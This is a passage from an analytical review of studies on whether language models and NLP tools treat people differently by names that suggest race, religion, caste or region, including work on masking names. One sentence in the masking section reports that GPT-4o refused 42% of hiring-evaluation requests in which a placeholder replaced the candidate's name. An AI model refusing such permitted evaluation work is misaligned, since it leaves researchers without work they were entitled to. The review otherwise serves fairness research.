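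A small gap can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no gap, but swapping the race associated with the name changed its answer in 7.4% of pairs, more than for GPT-3.5. The changes nearly canceled out, with 871 pairs favoring the white applicant and 904 the Black applicant. Race may not have caused most of them, since swapping men's and women's names within each race changed the answer in 7.1% of pairs. The model may be sensitive to names in general, as the models in the summarizing experiment were, but Gao and colleagues did not test this by comparing two names of the same race and sex.

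### Did alignment training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They think GPT-3.5 learned a preference for white names from its pretraining text, and that later post-training overcorrected and then moved models toward neutrality. They say the pattern is consistent with this explanation but did not test it directly.

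One difficulty is that the older generation consists of a single model, GPT-3.5. It also appears in all but one of the 2024 audits above, and its preferences varied by task.

| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Write an acceptance or rejection email | Accepted 28.2% of Hispanic women, 25.1% of white men and 24.5% of Hispanic men |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choose one of eight names | Chose white women most often in 28 of 40 occupations |
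| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a full application | Rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones |
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a short profile | Gave white applicants 2.12 points more callbacks than Black ones |

Updates to the model might explain part of the disagreement, since Gaebler and colleagues used a January 2024 version. But other models from 2023 did not consistently favor white names either. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) found that Anthropic's Claude 2 slightly favored people with non-white names, although the difference for Black names was not statistically significant.

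The evidence for a later move toward neutrality is also weak. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, going from +2.12 to −0.61 and then −0.14, but GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, has the second-largest preference for Black names. Gao and colleagues also report that models favoring Black names tend to favor women, which could mean that one kind of training produced both preferences. Across the 13 models tested for both, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3, and it is close to zero when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

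A better test is to compare the same model before and after post-training. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) makes this comparison for ten open models from 2025 or later. Each model chose between two applicants for a job, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age. The number of models that favored Black names was five both before and after post-training, while the number that favored white names fell from three to zero.

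On average, post-training raised the chances of applicants with Black names by 1.5 points relative to those with white names. Nearly all of this increase came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, which had favored white names by 7.1 and 6.5 points before post-training and had little preference afterward. In Olmo 3, post-training removed a two-point preference for Black names. Of the eight models that started with a preference, six ended with a smaller one.

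These results support part of the explanation, because post-training removed a preference for white names in some models. They give less support to the idea that post-training usually creates a preference for Black names, since three models gained one and three others lost one. The new preference was five points in Moonlight but only about one point in Granite 4 and Qwen 3.5. The results also can't show whether post-training caused the change between 2023 and 2024, because pretraining data and model size changed too.

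### Names and pain treatment

In the United States, minority patients receive less treatment for pain than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) checked whether language models reproduce this disparity. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with reasoning switched on or off. Their main evidence comes from 50 clinician-written cases. They presented each case with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian patients of both sexes, either stating the patient's race or giving only a first name that suggested it. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid, and at what dose.

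None of the 1,386 comparisons with white men remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. A less strict correction, applied within each model, left six significant differences, all of which favored Black patients and occurred when the prompt stated the patient's race.

The results for opioids were less precise. For 9 of 238 comparisons, the study could not rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the model offered an opioid. More than half of the configurations tested on these cases also offered one in at least 95% of responses about white men, which left few borderline decisions that a bias could change.

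A smaller part of the study, which used six other cases and two names per group, shows how one name can mislead an audit. Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but almost all of the difference came from one of the two white men's names, Greg Baker. Pain ratings for other patients averaged 0.133 points higher than his, but only 0.010 points higher than those for the other white man, Todd Walsh. If the audit had used only Greg Baker's name for white men, it might have reported a bias against them. Young and Matthews did not formally test the difference between the two names.

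The choice of model affected dose recommendations far more than the patient's name did. For the same white male patients, the share of responses recommending the high dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

Young and Matthews also cite earlier work consistent with a change between model generations. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and sex on the same set of cases, while a later study of GPT-4 and Gemini found no such effect on 40 real hospital cases. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no alignment training, so this comparison fits Gao and colleagues' explanation better than much of the hiring evidence does, but the two older models were also much less capable.

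### Why the studies disagree

The task affects how much influence a name can have. When a model has to choose one of eight equally qualified people and has only their names to distinguish them, a slight preference can decide nearly every choice. In a full application, the name is a few words in several pages, and a whole-number rating can hide a small preference. Wilson and Caliskan found larger differences in selection rates when they cut the résumés down to a name and a job title. Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable differences in five models from 2026 when they used complete files and rankings that allowed ties.

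The wording around a name can also matter. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in job advertisements led some models to favor non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit put those candidates at a disadvantage. But that study stated candidates' race outright, so the effect may be weaker with names. Claude 2 favored non-white people much less when only a name indicated their race.

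The names used in audits also differ in what they suggest besides race. Gao and colleagues and Bone and colleagues both used lists from Kline, Rose and Walters. The Black names on those lists include Hakim, Kareem, Rasheed and Aisha, and the surname Muhammad. The white surnames include Stoltzfus and Yoder, which are common among the Amish. A comparison of the Black and white names on these lists is therefore partly a comparison of religions. It also provides little evidence of how models treat Arab applicants, because the lists count several Arabic names as Black. None of the audits in this section tested Arab or Turkish names as separate groups.

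Studies include Hispanic and Asian names more often, but the results are just as mixed. GPT-3.5 rarely chose Hispanic names from a list, yet it rated teaching applicants with Hispanic names higher than those with white names. Asian applicants also received higher ratings than white applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, but Lukk found that models ranked Asian claimants slightly below white claimants.

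Finally, an audit's result depends on which versions of a résumé are compared. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with Black, Hispanic and white names to the same résumés without a name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified applicant lower with all three kinds of name than with no name. An auditor who compared only the Black names with the nameless version could have mistaken this general penalty for racial bias.

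### Small differences near a cut-off

Whether a small average difference matters depends on where an employer sets the passing score. Suppose 10,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B, apply for jobs. A model's scores for group A follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The model scores everyone in group B one point lower because of their names.

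| Passing score | Group A passes | Group B passes | Difference in pass rates | Group B's rate as a share of group A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5,000 | 4,602 | 4.0 points | 92% |
| 80 | 228 | 179 | 0.5 points | 79% |

The one-point penalty causes 398 people to fail when the passing score is 60 and 49 when it is 80. The gap in percentage points is larger at 60 because many people score close to that cut-off. The ratio of pass rates shows a larger disparity at 80, where few people pass and the 49 are over a fifth of those who would have passed without the penalty. Under the EEOC's "four-fifths" rule, a ratio of 80% or lower is a warning sign, so the same penalty would raise a concern at a passing score of 80 but not at 60.

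An and colleagues found that, averaged over all prompts, Mistral-7B accepted white men 2.3 points more often than Hispanic men. The model accepted 98% of both groups when the prompt called the applicant "highly qualified" and rejected almost everyone when the prompt called the applicant "not qualified". Among "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 52.8% of white men and 45.1% of Hispanic men, a gap of 7.7 points. An audit that included many obvious cases would therefore understate the name's effect on borderline applicants.

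### When many employers use similar models

An applicant whom one employer treats unfairly can apply to another, but this helps less if both use the same software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use that software.

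Bone and colleagues studied what happens when employers use different models that make similar decisions. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model independently had a 50% chance of rejecting an applicant, at least nine would reject the same person about 1% of the time. If all ten always agreed, they would exclude half of all applicants.

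The models excluded 5.6% of applicants before post-training and 17.3% afterward, mainly because post-trained models agreed more about who was better qualified. Exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, sex and age, and age explained most of the variation. On average, the models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Racial differences were much smaller, and where post-trained models had a clear racial preference, it was for Black names.

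The overall rates probably don't describe a real labor market, because in each test all ten models compared the applicant with the same competitor for the same job. A real applicant would face different competitors at each company. The rates also depend on the task. When the models rated applicants one at a time, the post-trained versions excluded between 47% and 55% of each group.

An arbitrary low score for one person's name could also do more harm when employers share a model. Greg Baker can look for work elsewhere if a single employer's model gives him low scores, but if most employers use that model, he may get the same low score each time he applies. Bone and colleagues did not measure whether models agree about individual names.

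## Unequal treatment of religious names

A language model may react differently to the word "Muslim" than to a name like Salim, which only suggests that someone is Muslim, so results for the word may not hold for names. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) describes the literature on religious bias in language models as scant, and most of the findings it reviews, such as a tendency to associate Islam with violence, concern explicit mentions of a religion.

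### Names and explicit religious words

A classifier trained to detect abusive comments can learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse, because the word often appears in arguments about religion, some of them hostile. Hasan, in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Toxicity Classification for Muslim Identity Contexts*, found a tenfold disparity of this kind, with the classifier wrongly flagging 2.7% of harmless comments related to Muslims. Reweighting the training comments reduced the figure to 0.15%. But the correction targeted words for Muslim identity, so it might not change how the classifier treats a comment containing the name "Salim", which mostly appears in text about a particular person.

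Hemmatian and Varshney found a similar limit in 2022, according to *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026). Further training had corrected models' openly biased responses, but bias still appeared when prompts contained common Muslim names.

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, compared words and names directly. They used a language model to write everyday questions in which a person's group should not affect the answer. The model kept rewriting the questions to draw more biased answers from five smaller models, and the researchers then removed unsuitable ones. The final set included 135 questions about religion, each in a Christian, Muslim, Hindu and Jewish version, along with others about sex and race. Nine larger models answered them, and another model compared the answers and scored them:

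score = bias × (1 − relevance ÷ 5) × (1 − acknowledgment ÷ 5)

Each item on the right ranges from 1 to 5. Bias measures how unequal the answers are, relevance measures how far the question justified a difference, and acknowledgment measures how openly the answers discussed the bias. Refusing to answer for some groups lowers the score.

When the researchers replaced the group words with typical names, the average score fell by about 40%. This may understate the change, because answers with no bias still score 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For example, if relevance and acknowledgment stay at 1, a 40% fall from a bias rating of 3 leaves 1.8, which removes 60% of the bias because a rating of 1 means no bias. But the researchers had selected questions whose explicit versions drew biased answers, so almost any rewording would probably have lowered the score somewhat. Names seem to trigger less bias than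 explicit words in these models, but the 40% is an average over sex, race and religion, so it doesn't show how much less for religion.

### The bail model in Uttar Pradesh

The bail experiment by Girhepuje and colleagues is one of the few to swap religious names in a decision with serious consequences. The researchers drew 10,000 cases at random from more than 900,000 Hindi legal documents. Courts had granted bail in 36% of the sampled cases and denied it in the rest.

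To reduce each case to a few words, the researchers used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. It produced 85 topics, each with ten keywords. One topic included the Hindi words for "deceased", "dowry", "marriage" and "in-laws' house", so it evidently covered dowry deaths. Each case received three keywords from its strongest topic and two from its second strongest. A language model then assigned the two crime categories based on the topic keywords.

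Swapping Hindu names, such as Kuldeep, with Muslim ones, such as Rizwan, changed the predicted probability of denial much more for some crimes than for others.

| Crime | Difference in predicted probability of denial |
|---|---|
| Theft | 0.48 |
| Dowry | 0.38 |
| Murder | 0.071 |
| Drugs | 0.054 |
| Overall | 0.237 |

A difference of 0.48 could mean that the chance of denial rises from 30% to 78%. Changing one word can cause a jump this large because it can send a case down another branch of the decision tree, where the probability is very different. The figures don't show which community the model favored.

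To find the direction of the effect, the researchers tried several Hindu and Muslim names in each of a few murder and dowry cases and counted how often the predicted ruling changed. The table shows the totals.

| Crime | Cases | Change counted | With Hindu names | With Muslim names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 11 | Denial to bail | 69 | 53 |
| Dowry | 3 | Bail to denial | 22 | 13 |

Girhepuje and colleagues conclude that Hindu names helped in murder cases and hurt in dowry cases. However, Hindu names changed the prediction more often in both sets of cases. The direction differs because the model had predicted denial in all the murder cases and bail in all the dowry cases. To show a real reversal, they would have needed to count changes in both directions for each crime.

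The tables also give counts without the number of names tried. If the researchers tried 13 Hindu names and 9 Muslim names on each case (the highest counts for any single murder case), Muslim names would have helped more in the murder cases, changing 54% of predictions against 48% for Hindu names. Hindu names would still have hurt more in the dowry cases, at 56% against 48%, so the model would have disfavored Hindus in both crimes.

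The way names entered the model causes further problems. The keywords describe a topic, so a name could become a keyword because it was common in similar cases, even if it wasn't the accused's name. One example in the paper has the keywords "Mohammad", "cow slaughter", "animals" and "recovered", and the language model categorized it as murder and riot, so some of the "murder" cases may have involved cattle. The language model's input also included the name when it chose the categories. The swap left those categories unchanged, so the test would have missed any effect the name had through them.

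Girhepuje and colleagues call their measure demographic parity, but they calculated name sensitivity, so their figure of 0.237 is not the difference in predicted bail rates between Hindu and Muslim defendants. They also don't report the tree's accuracy, although always predicting denial would have been right 64% of the time. They call for research on debiasing but didn't try masking names or any other remedy. The experiment shows that names affected this model's predictions, but it is weak evidence about which religion those predictions favored.

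### Religion in economic advice

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Indian audit, stated people's identities explicitly. It asked nine language models for economic advice, such as what salary a computer science graduate should expect or what price a freelance developer should quote. Each prompt included one of 87 phrases identifying someone's religion, caste, region, gender, disability or type of settlement, while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Twelve of the phrases concerned religion. The audit used every prompt in both English and Hinglish, an everyday mix of Hindi and English.

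They compared each pair of answers by dividing the difference by the average of the two. If a model suggests a salary of 800,000 rupees for one person and 1,000,000 for another, the gap is 200,000 ÷ 900,000, or 22%. They also used Kendall's W to measure how consistently a model ranked the groups. W is 1 if the order never changes and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the results for religion.

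| Model | Average gap, English | Average gap, Hinglish | Kendall's W, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 6.5% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 14.1% | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.8% | 11.2% | 0.18 |
| GLM 5.1 | 16.8% | 18.5% | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.2% | 8.1% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 19.1% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.2% | 38.3% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.4% | 27.5% | 0.15 |
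| Sarvam 105B | 41.5% | 35.3% | 0.07 |

The gaps are large, but they are absolute differences, so they don't show that any one religion is penalized. Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest gap in English but no statistically significant order among the religions. Rewording a question also changed the order. For each model, the researchers compared the rankings of religions across different wordings of the same question and recorded the lowest correlation. The lowest correlations averaged only 0.24 in English and 0.16 in Hinglish.

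Some models showed a pattern by religion. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, tended to give higher figures for Jains and lower ones for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the main religions fairly evenly. But much of the variation in the table looks like instability. The audit would be easier to interpret if it had also measured the effect of an irrelevant phrase, such as one about a hobby.

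Nair and colleagues note that they didn't test implicit cues such as names. Signing a question "Salim" might shift the model's answer less, or less predictably, than writing "I am Muslim", or it might not shift the answer at all.

### Sentiment tools in Bengali and English

Hindus and Muslims who speak Bengali often have different names and use different words for relatives. *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing* (Das, Guha and colleagues, 2024) used these differences to test 13 publicly available tools that score how positive a Bengali text is. In one pair of sentences, the speaker mentions talking to an elder sister, called either *didi*, the usual Hindu word, or *apa*, the usual Muslim one. On a scale from 0 to 1, one tool scored the sentence with *didi* 0.00003 and the sentence with *apa* 0.99.

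Over the whole dataset, five tools consistently gave lower scores to the Hindu sentences, four gave lower scores to the Muslim ones, and four showed no consistent difference. Das and colleagues repeated each test on ten separate parts of the data, so the patterns are unlikely to come from a few unusual sentences. But these counts of tools don't show how large the typical difference in scores was.

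The results also provide little evidence about names. The dataset has 11,724 pairs of sentences with explicit religious words, at least nine times as many as it has with names and kinship terms, and the researchers combined all of them in the religion test. They compared explicit with implicit cues only for nationality, where the implicit cue was vocabulary, such as *pani* for "water" in Bangladesh and *jol* in India. The tools scored sentences that stated a nationality lower than those that only suggested one, but the two sets of sentences were about different things, which could explain the difference.

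Das and colleagues also asked whether the tools favored their developers' own religion. Both tools by Hindu developers favored Hindus. Of the five by Muslim developers, two favored Muslims, one favored Hindus and two had no consistent preference. The relationship was not statistically significant, but seven tools are too few to rule it out.

Bhatt, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP*, ran a similar test in English. They took sentences from Indian news and magazines, swapped the religious terms, and scored the results with a common sentiment classifier. "Muslim" and "Hindu" lowered the scores, while "Jain" and "Christian" raised them. Among caste terms, the classifier had negative associations with "Dalit" and "OBC" (Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged communities).

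Bhatt and colleagues used personal names only to test for gender bias, but their result matters for religion too. With American names, MuRIL, a model trained on more Indian text, seemed less biased than Google's multilingual BERT, but tests with Indian names showed that MuRIL had learned more gender stereotypes about those names. An audit can therefore make a model look fair by using names the model has learned little about. Bhatt and colleagues also point out that India has no large public resource linking names to communities, which makes Indian names that signal religion harder to find.

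### Names that suggest caste or region

Two hiring audits varied Indian names but didn't test religion. In one of them, *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 50 interview transcripts from Indian students. Each transcript appeared under eight names, one for each combination of sex, caste (upper or lower) and region (North or South India), drawn from a list of 60. Neither caste nor region had a significant effect on any of the four scores, including hireability. The researchers instructed the model not to speculate about the candidate's background, which may have reduced any effect. They didn't calculate how large a difference the test could have missed.

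In the same study, transcripts from Indian candidates scored lower than those from British candidates even after the researchers removed the names. The hireability gap was 0.44 points on a five-point scale after adjusting for vocabulary, sentence length and other language features. A name swap could not detect this gap between the groups. The gap may not reflect bias, because all the Indian candidates were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British candidates were 30 or older and may have had more work experience.

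Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four open models résumés with surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, or surnames from outside those groups. The average scores did not differ significantly, but some individual scores did. One model gave a software engineer's résumé 85 under both Pooja Nadar, whose surname was in the first group, and Pooja Duraisamy. After the researchers removed two required qualifications, it scored the résumé 55 for Nadar and 78 for Duraisamy. In another case, the person with a surname from the first group scored 23 points higher. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so the examples illustrate how unstable the scores can be but do not show an effect of caste. A separate test with American names included a South Asian group but did not divide it by religion.

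### Why the labels are hard to separate

Finding no bias by caste or region doesn't rule out bias by religion, but changing a name to signal a different religion often changes the implied caste and region too. Indian law has reserved Scheduled Caste status for Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a surname like Paswan suggests both a caste and that its bearer is not Muslim. If a tester replaces Paswan with Khan and the score rises, the model may have preferred Muslims or penalized Dalits.

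Nationality causes a similar problem. Most Bangladeshis are Muslim, so a tester might use Bangladeshi identity as a proxy for Islam. In the audit by Das and colleagues, this would have reversed the result for five of the nine tools that consistently scored one religion's sentences lower than the other's. Three of the four tools that scored Muslim sentences lower than Hindu ones scored Bangladeshi sentences higher than Indian ones, and two of the five that scored Hindu sentences lower also scored Bangladeshi sentences lower than Indian ones.

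A model's associations can differ from those in the population. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the religions that Cohere's Command R+ model assigned to people. When the prompt did not specify race, 60% were Christian and none were Muslim. When it specified Black people, 44% were Muslim and 20% Christian. When it specified white people, 72% were Jewish and 2% Christian. Each figure comes from only 50 responses, but the differences are too large to be chance. With such a model, a name chosen to signal race could also signal a religion the tester had not considered.

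### A test that could separate religion from nationality

One solution is to keep everything except religion as similar as possible, as in the French experiment with Khadija and Marie Diouf. In Bengal, Hindus and Muslims share some surnames, including Mondal. A tester could therefore compare Subrata Mondal, whose first name suggests a Hindu, with Rafiqul Mondal, whose first name suggests a Muslim. Both names sound Bengali. The application could state the person's citizenship, so that the tester could vary nationality separately. Suppose a model gives these average scores:

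| Citizenship | Hindu first names | Muslim first names |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 74 | 70 |
| Bangladeshi | 68 | 64 |

Muslim names lower the score by 4 points for both nationalities, and Bangladeshi citizenship lowers it by 6 points for both religions. A test that compared only Indian Hindus with Bangladeshi Muslims would show a 10-point gap, but not how much of it came from the name and how much from citizenship. If the penalty for Muslim names were 1 point among Indians and 7 among Bangladeshis, the model would be reacting to the combination of name and citizenship, and the average penalty of 4 points would hide this.

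The test would need about 20 first names per religion, matched for age and how common they are. It should also swap names within each religion, for example replacing Subrata with another Hindu name. This would show how much the score changes with the name when religion stays the same, which the bail experiment did not separate from the effect of religion. The applications should be borderline, like the one in *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias. Its hiring test describes a project manager with enough experience but no formal certification, for whom a score of 3 or 4 out of 5 would be reasonable.

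Before the test, the tester should ask the model in a separate conversation what each name suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* did this for gender and ethnicity, and every model associated the names with the intended groups. The questions should also cover religion, nationality, caste and class. Another version of the application could state the person's religion instead of giving a name, so that the two can be compared directly.

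Caste would still be hard to control for, because a surname that suggests a particular caste for a Hindu may suggest a different status, or none, for a Muslim. Repeating the test with other shared surnames would show whether the result depends on Mondal. The test also could not cover the many Indian Christians who have the same names as Hindus.

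## What masking names does to disparities and accuracy

If a model scores Subrata Mondal and Rafiqul Mondal differently, the simplest response is to mask their first names. This is bound to work when the name is the only difference between two applications, because the model then receives the same text twice. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese job candidates, language models rated women 0.139 points higher than men when the applications included names. Removing the names cut the difference by 0.135 points. The remaining 0.004 points were noise, since the models sometimes gave identical texts different scores.

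Real applicants differ in more than their names, so masking may leave much of the gap between groups in place. It can also reduce accuracy, and the software that finds names works better for some groups than for others.

### Finding and replacing names

Early masking programs followed handwritten rules or looked up each word in a list of names, which misses names that aren't on the list. Most current ones use named entity recognition, according to *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022). A trained model labels the words that refer to people, places or organizations. It has to use context, since "Will" can be a name or a verb.

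The program then deletes or replaces each name. This choice matters most when a text mentions several people, as in "Salim lent Ravi money, and Ravi threatened Salim."

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | lent money, and threatened |
| One placeholder for everyone | Person lent Person money, and Person threatened Person |
| Numbered placeholders | Person 1 lent Person 2 money, and Person 2 threatened Person 1 |
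| A new random name each time | Alex lent Sam money, and Chris threatened Pat |
| One substitute name per person | Alex lent Sam money, and Sam threatened Alex |

The first two methods obscure who threatened whom, and the fourth makes two people look like four. Only numbered placeholders and consistent substitutes avoid both problems. *Privacy Guarantees for De-identifying Text Transformations* (2020) predicts that consistent substitutes will help models for this reason. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) notes that placeholders also make a text much harder to read. These differences matter little for a résumé with one name at the top.

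California requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police report with names, explicit mentions of race and descriptions of skin color removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) describe bc2, a program they built to do this with a language model. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The program keeps a list of the people it has masked, so the person labeled "Victim 3" in one document has the same label in the next. It also rejects a result if the language model has changed too much of the other wording.

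Unlike placeholders, substitute names may themselves affect a model's predictions. In the earlier lending example, whether an applicant had a group A or group B name decided the model's verdict for 40 of every 100 applicants. Random names would remove the link between those verdicts and the applicants' real groups, but would leave the 40 decisions to chance. Giving every applicant the same name would at least apply one rule to all of them.

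### Masking at training, at use or both

A developer can mask names in the training texts, in the texts the model is later used on, or in both. Masking names in only one set can have odd effects.

Suppose a lender approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B although their files were identical. A logistic regression trained on those decisions starts from group B's approval rate and adds a bonus for a group A name. If the lender deletes names only when using the model, nobody gets the bonus, so the model gives everyone a 45% chance and a threshold of 50% refuses every applicant. If the developer also deletes the names before training, the model learns the overall approval rate of 52.5%, and the same threshold approves every applicant. Both versions treat the groups alike, but the first does so by treating everyone as a member of group B. If the formula had started from group A's rate and subtracted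 a penalty for group B names, the model would have approved everyone when names were deleted only at use.

Masking only the training texts can make a model rely more on the masked words when they appear in later inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a neural network on biographies without names or pronouns, then ran it on biographies that still contained "she". The network put much more weight on the word than one trained with pronouns. They attribute this to the pretrained word embeddings, so the same could happen with names.

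Users of a commercial language model can mask names only in the texts they send to it, and the model may handle the placeholders badly. In the Japanese hiring study, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the candidate's name, so the researchers left the model out of that comparison.

### Names that the software misses

Mansfield and colleagues tested three masking tools on 32 messages from customer service chats, such as "Thank you" followed by a name. They inserted first names from American mortgage applications, using only names for which more than 75% of bearers reported the same race or ethnicity. They also matched the groups on how common the names were. Because Asian names in the data were much rarer than Black or Hispanic ones, they needed two sets of white names. The table shows how often each tool missed a name.

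| First names | Amazon | Google | Microsoft Presidio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 38.2% | 51.2% | 29.2% |
| White, equally common | 25.3% | 18.6% | 25.8% |
| Black | 20.0% | 18.1% | 29.5% |
| Hispanic | 28.4% | 12.4% | 24.7% |
| White, equally common | 21.3% | 18.5% | 20.0% |

All three tools detected Asian names less reliably than white ones, although the difference for Presidio wasn't statistically significant. The results for Black and Hispanic names depended on the tool. In a separate test with the names of children born in New York City, which the researchers did not match for frequency, Google's tool missed 62.8% of Black girls' names and 32.9% of white girls' names. Full names are easier to detect, and for members of Congress the same tool missed 12.1% of Asian names and 6.7% of white ones.

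Many of the missed names were short or had another meaning in English. The Asian names that the tools missed most often included Man, My, In, Do and So. Across all groups, the tools missed 42% of first names with a second meaning and 24% of the others. But second meanings don't explain the whole difference between groups, because the tools missed Blessing, a mostly Black name, far more often than Joy, a mostly Asian one. The study has almost nothing on religion. Said, an Arabic name classed as white in the mortgage data, was among the names missed most often, presumably because it is also a verb, while Maher, another Arabic name, was among those missed least often.

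Medical records show similar differences. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) tested nine name-masking tools on 16,000 notes, made by putting names that varied by race, sex and popularity into 100 templates based on hospital discharge notes. The best tool found 97.4% of the names and the worst 62.9%. On average, the tools found rare white names more reliably than more common Asian ones. One tool, Philter, had no measurable racial gap, but only 23% of what it removed was names. A tool can treat groups equally by deleting a lot of ordinary text, but that makes the text much less useful.

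Xiao and colleagues improved two name-detection tools by retraining them on clinical notes filled with names from every group. The share of names that spaCy found rose from 62% to 95%. For NeuroNER, the average gap between each racial group's detection rate and the overall rate fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points. Retraining NeuroNER on the same notes with only very popular names instead increased the gap to 6.5 points.

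These percentages count individual names. Long documents contain many names, so even a fairly good tool can leave at least one in most of them. Walia and colleagues ran several programs on 1,067 police narratives of at least 250 words. Presidio left at least one name in 71.3% of the narratives, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, did so in 66.6%. Their own program, bc2, left at least one in 2.1%, but they had used some of the same narratives to improve it, so its rate on new narratives may be somewhat higher.

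Uneven masking can also turn the presence of a name into a clue to ethnicity. If there were equal numbers of Asian and white applicants, and Google's tool missed their first names at the rates in the table, 51.2 ÷ (51.2 + 18.6), or 73%, of the files that still showed a name after masking would belong to Asian applicants. A model trained on such files could learn to mark down any application with a visible name.

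*Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts CVs, found that a middle initial stopped the masking software from detecting a name, so "Ada K. Lovelace" went through unmasked. After a repair, the software removed 96.6% of surnames from 300 CVs. A missed name would have done little harm in this case, because changing the names to ones with different gender and ethnic associations moved scores by only about 0.6 points out of 100, close to the effect of changing the phone number.

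### Biographies with and without names

The most direct test of how masking text affects group gaps used 397,340 online biographies, covering 28 occupations, which De-Arteaga and colleagues collected from a public archive of web pages. Each biography opened with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and a model had to predict the occupation from the rest. The researchers "scrubbed" a biography by deleting the person's first name, gendered pronouns, and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms.

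In *What's in a Name? Reducing Bias in Bios without Access to Protected Attributes*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) trained the same simple classifier on the original and scrubbed biographies. They measured accuracy by the balanced true positive rate, which averages the rates for the 28 occupations, so rappers (1,406 biographies) count as much as professors (118,400).

For each occupation, they also calculated the gap in true positive rates between men and women and between white and non-white people. For each comparison, they combined the 28 gaps by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 1 and 7 points combine to 5, while their ordinary average is 4. The table shows the results without any other debiasing.

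| Measure | Original | Scrubbed |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced true positive rate | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| Combined gender gap | 17.3 points | 11.1 points |
| Combined race gap | 5.1 points | 4.9 points |
| Largest gender gap in any occupation | 51.1 points | 38.5 points |
| Largest race gap in any occupation | 12.1 points | 12.3 points |

Scrubbing barely reduced accuracy. It cut the combined gender gap by more than a third but hardly changed the race gap. The figures are averages of four runs, given without error ranges, so the 0.2-point fall could be due to chance.

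Pronouns probably explain much of the contrast. A biography may say "she" or "her" in every sentence, and scrubbing removed these along with the first name, so the fall in the gender gap doesn't show the effect of deleting names alone. Pronouns don't indicate race, so the race result is closer to a test of names, though it also has limitations.

First, the scrubbing list didn't include surnames. A surname such as Nguyen could stay in the text and still suggest the person's ethnicity.

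Second, the classifier ignored any word that appeared fewer than 20 times in the data, including many names, so deleting a rare first name couldn't change its prediction. If distinctively non-white names were more often rare, as they were for women in Wolfe and Caliskan's counts, the test would understate the effect of masking on a model that processes every name.

Third, Romanov and colleagues inferred people's race from their names instead of asking them. They classed each first name and each surname as white or non-white, and when the two disagreed, they effectively chose the label at random. Errors in these labels make real gaps look smaller, both before and after scrubbing. The "non-white" category also combined Black, Asian and Hispanic people, so a gap that hurt one group could cancel out a gap that helped another.

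Finally, chance keeps the combined gap above zero even for a model that treats everyone alike. If a quarter of the rappers' biographies were in the test set, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, it would include about 350 rappers. If 100 of them counted as non-white, and the model had an 80% chance of identifying each rapper regardless of race, chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly 5 points. Most occupations had many more people, so chance probably explains only part of the 4.9 points that remained.

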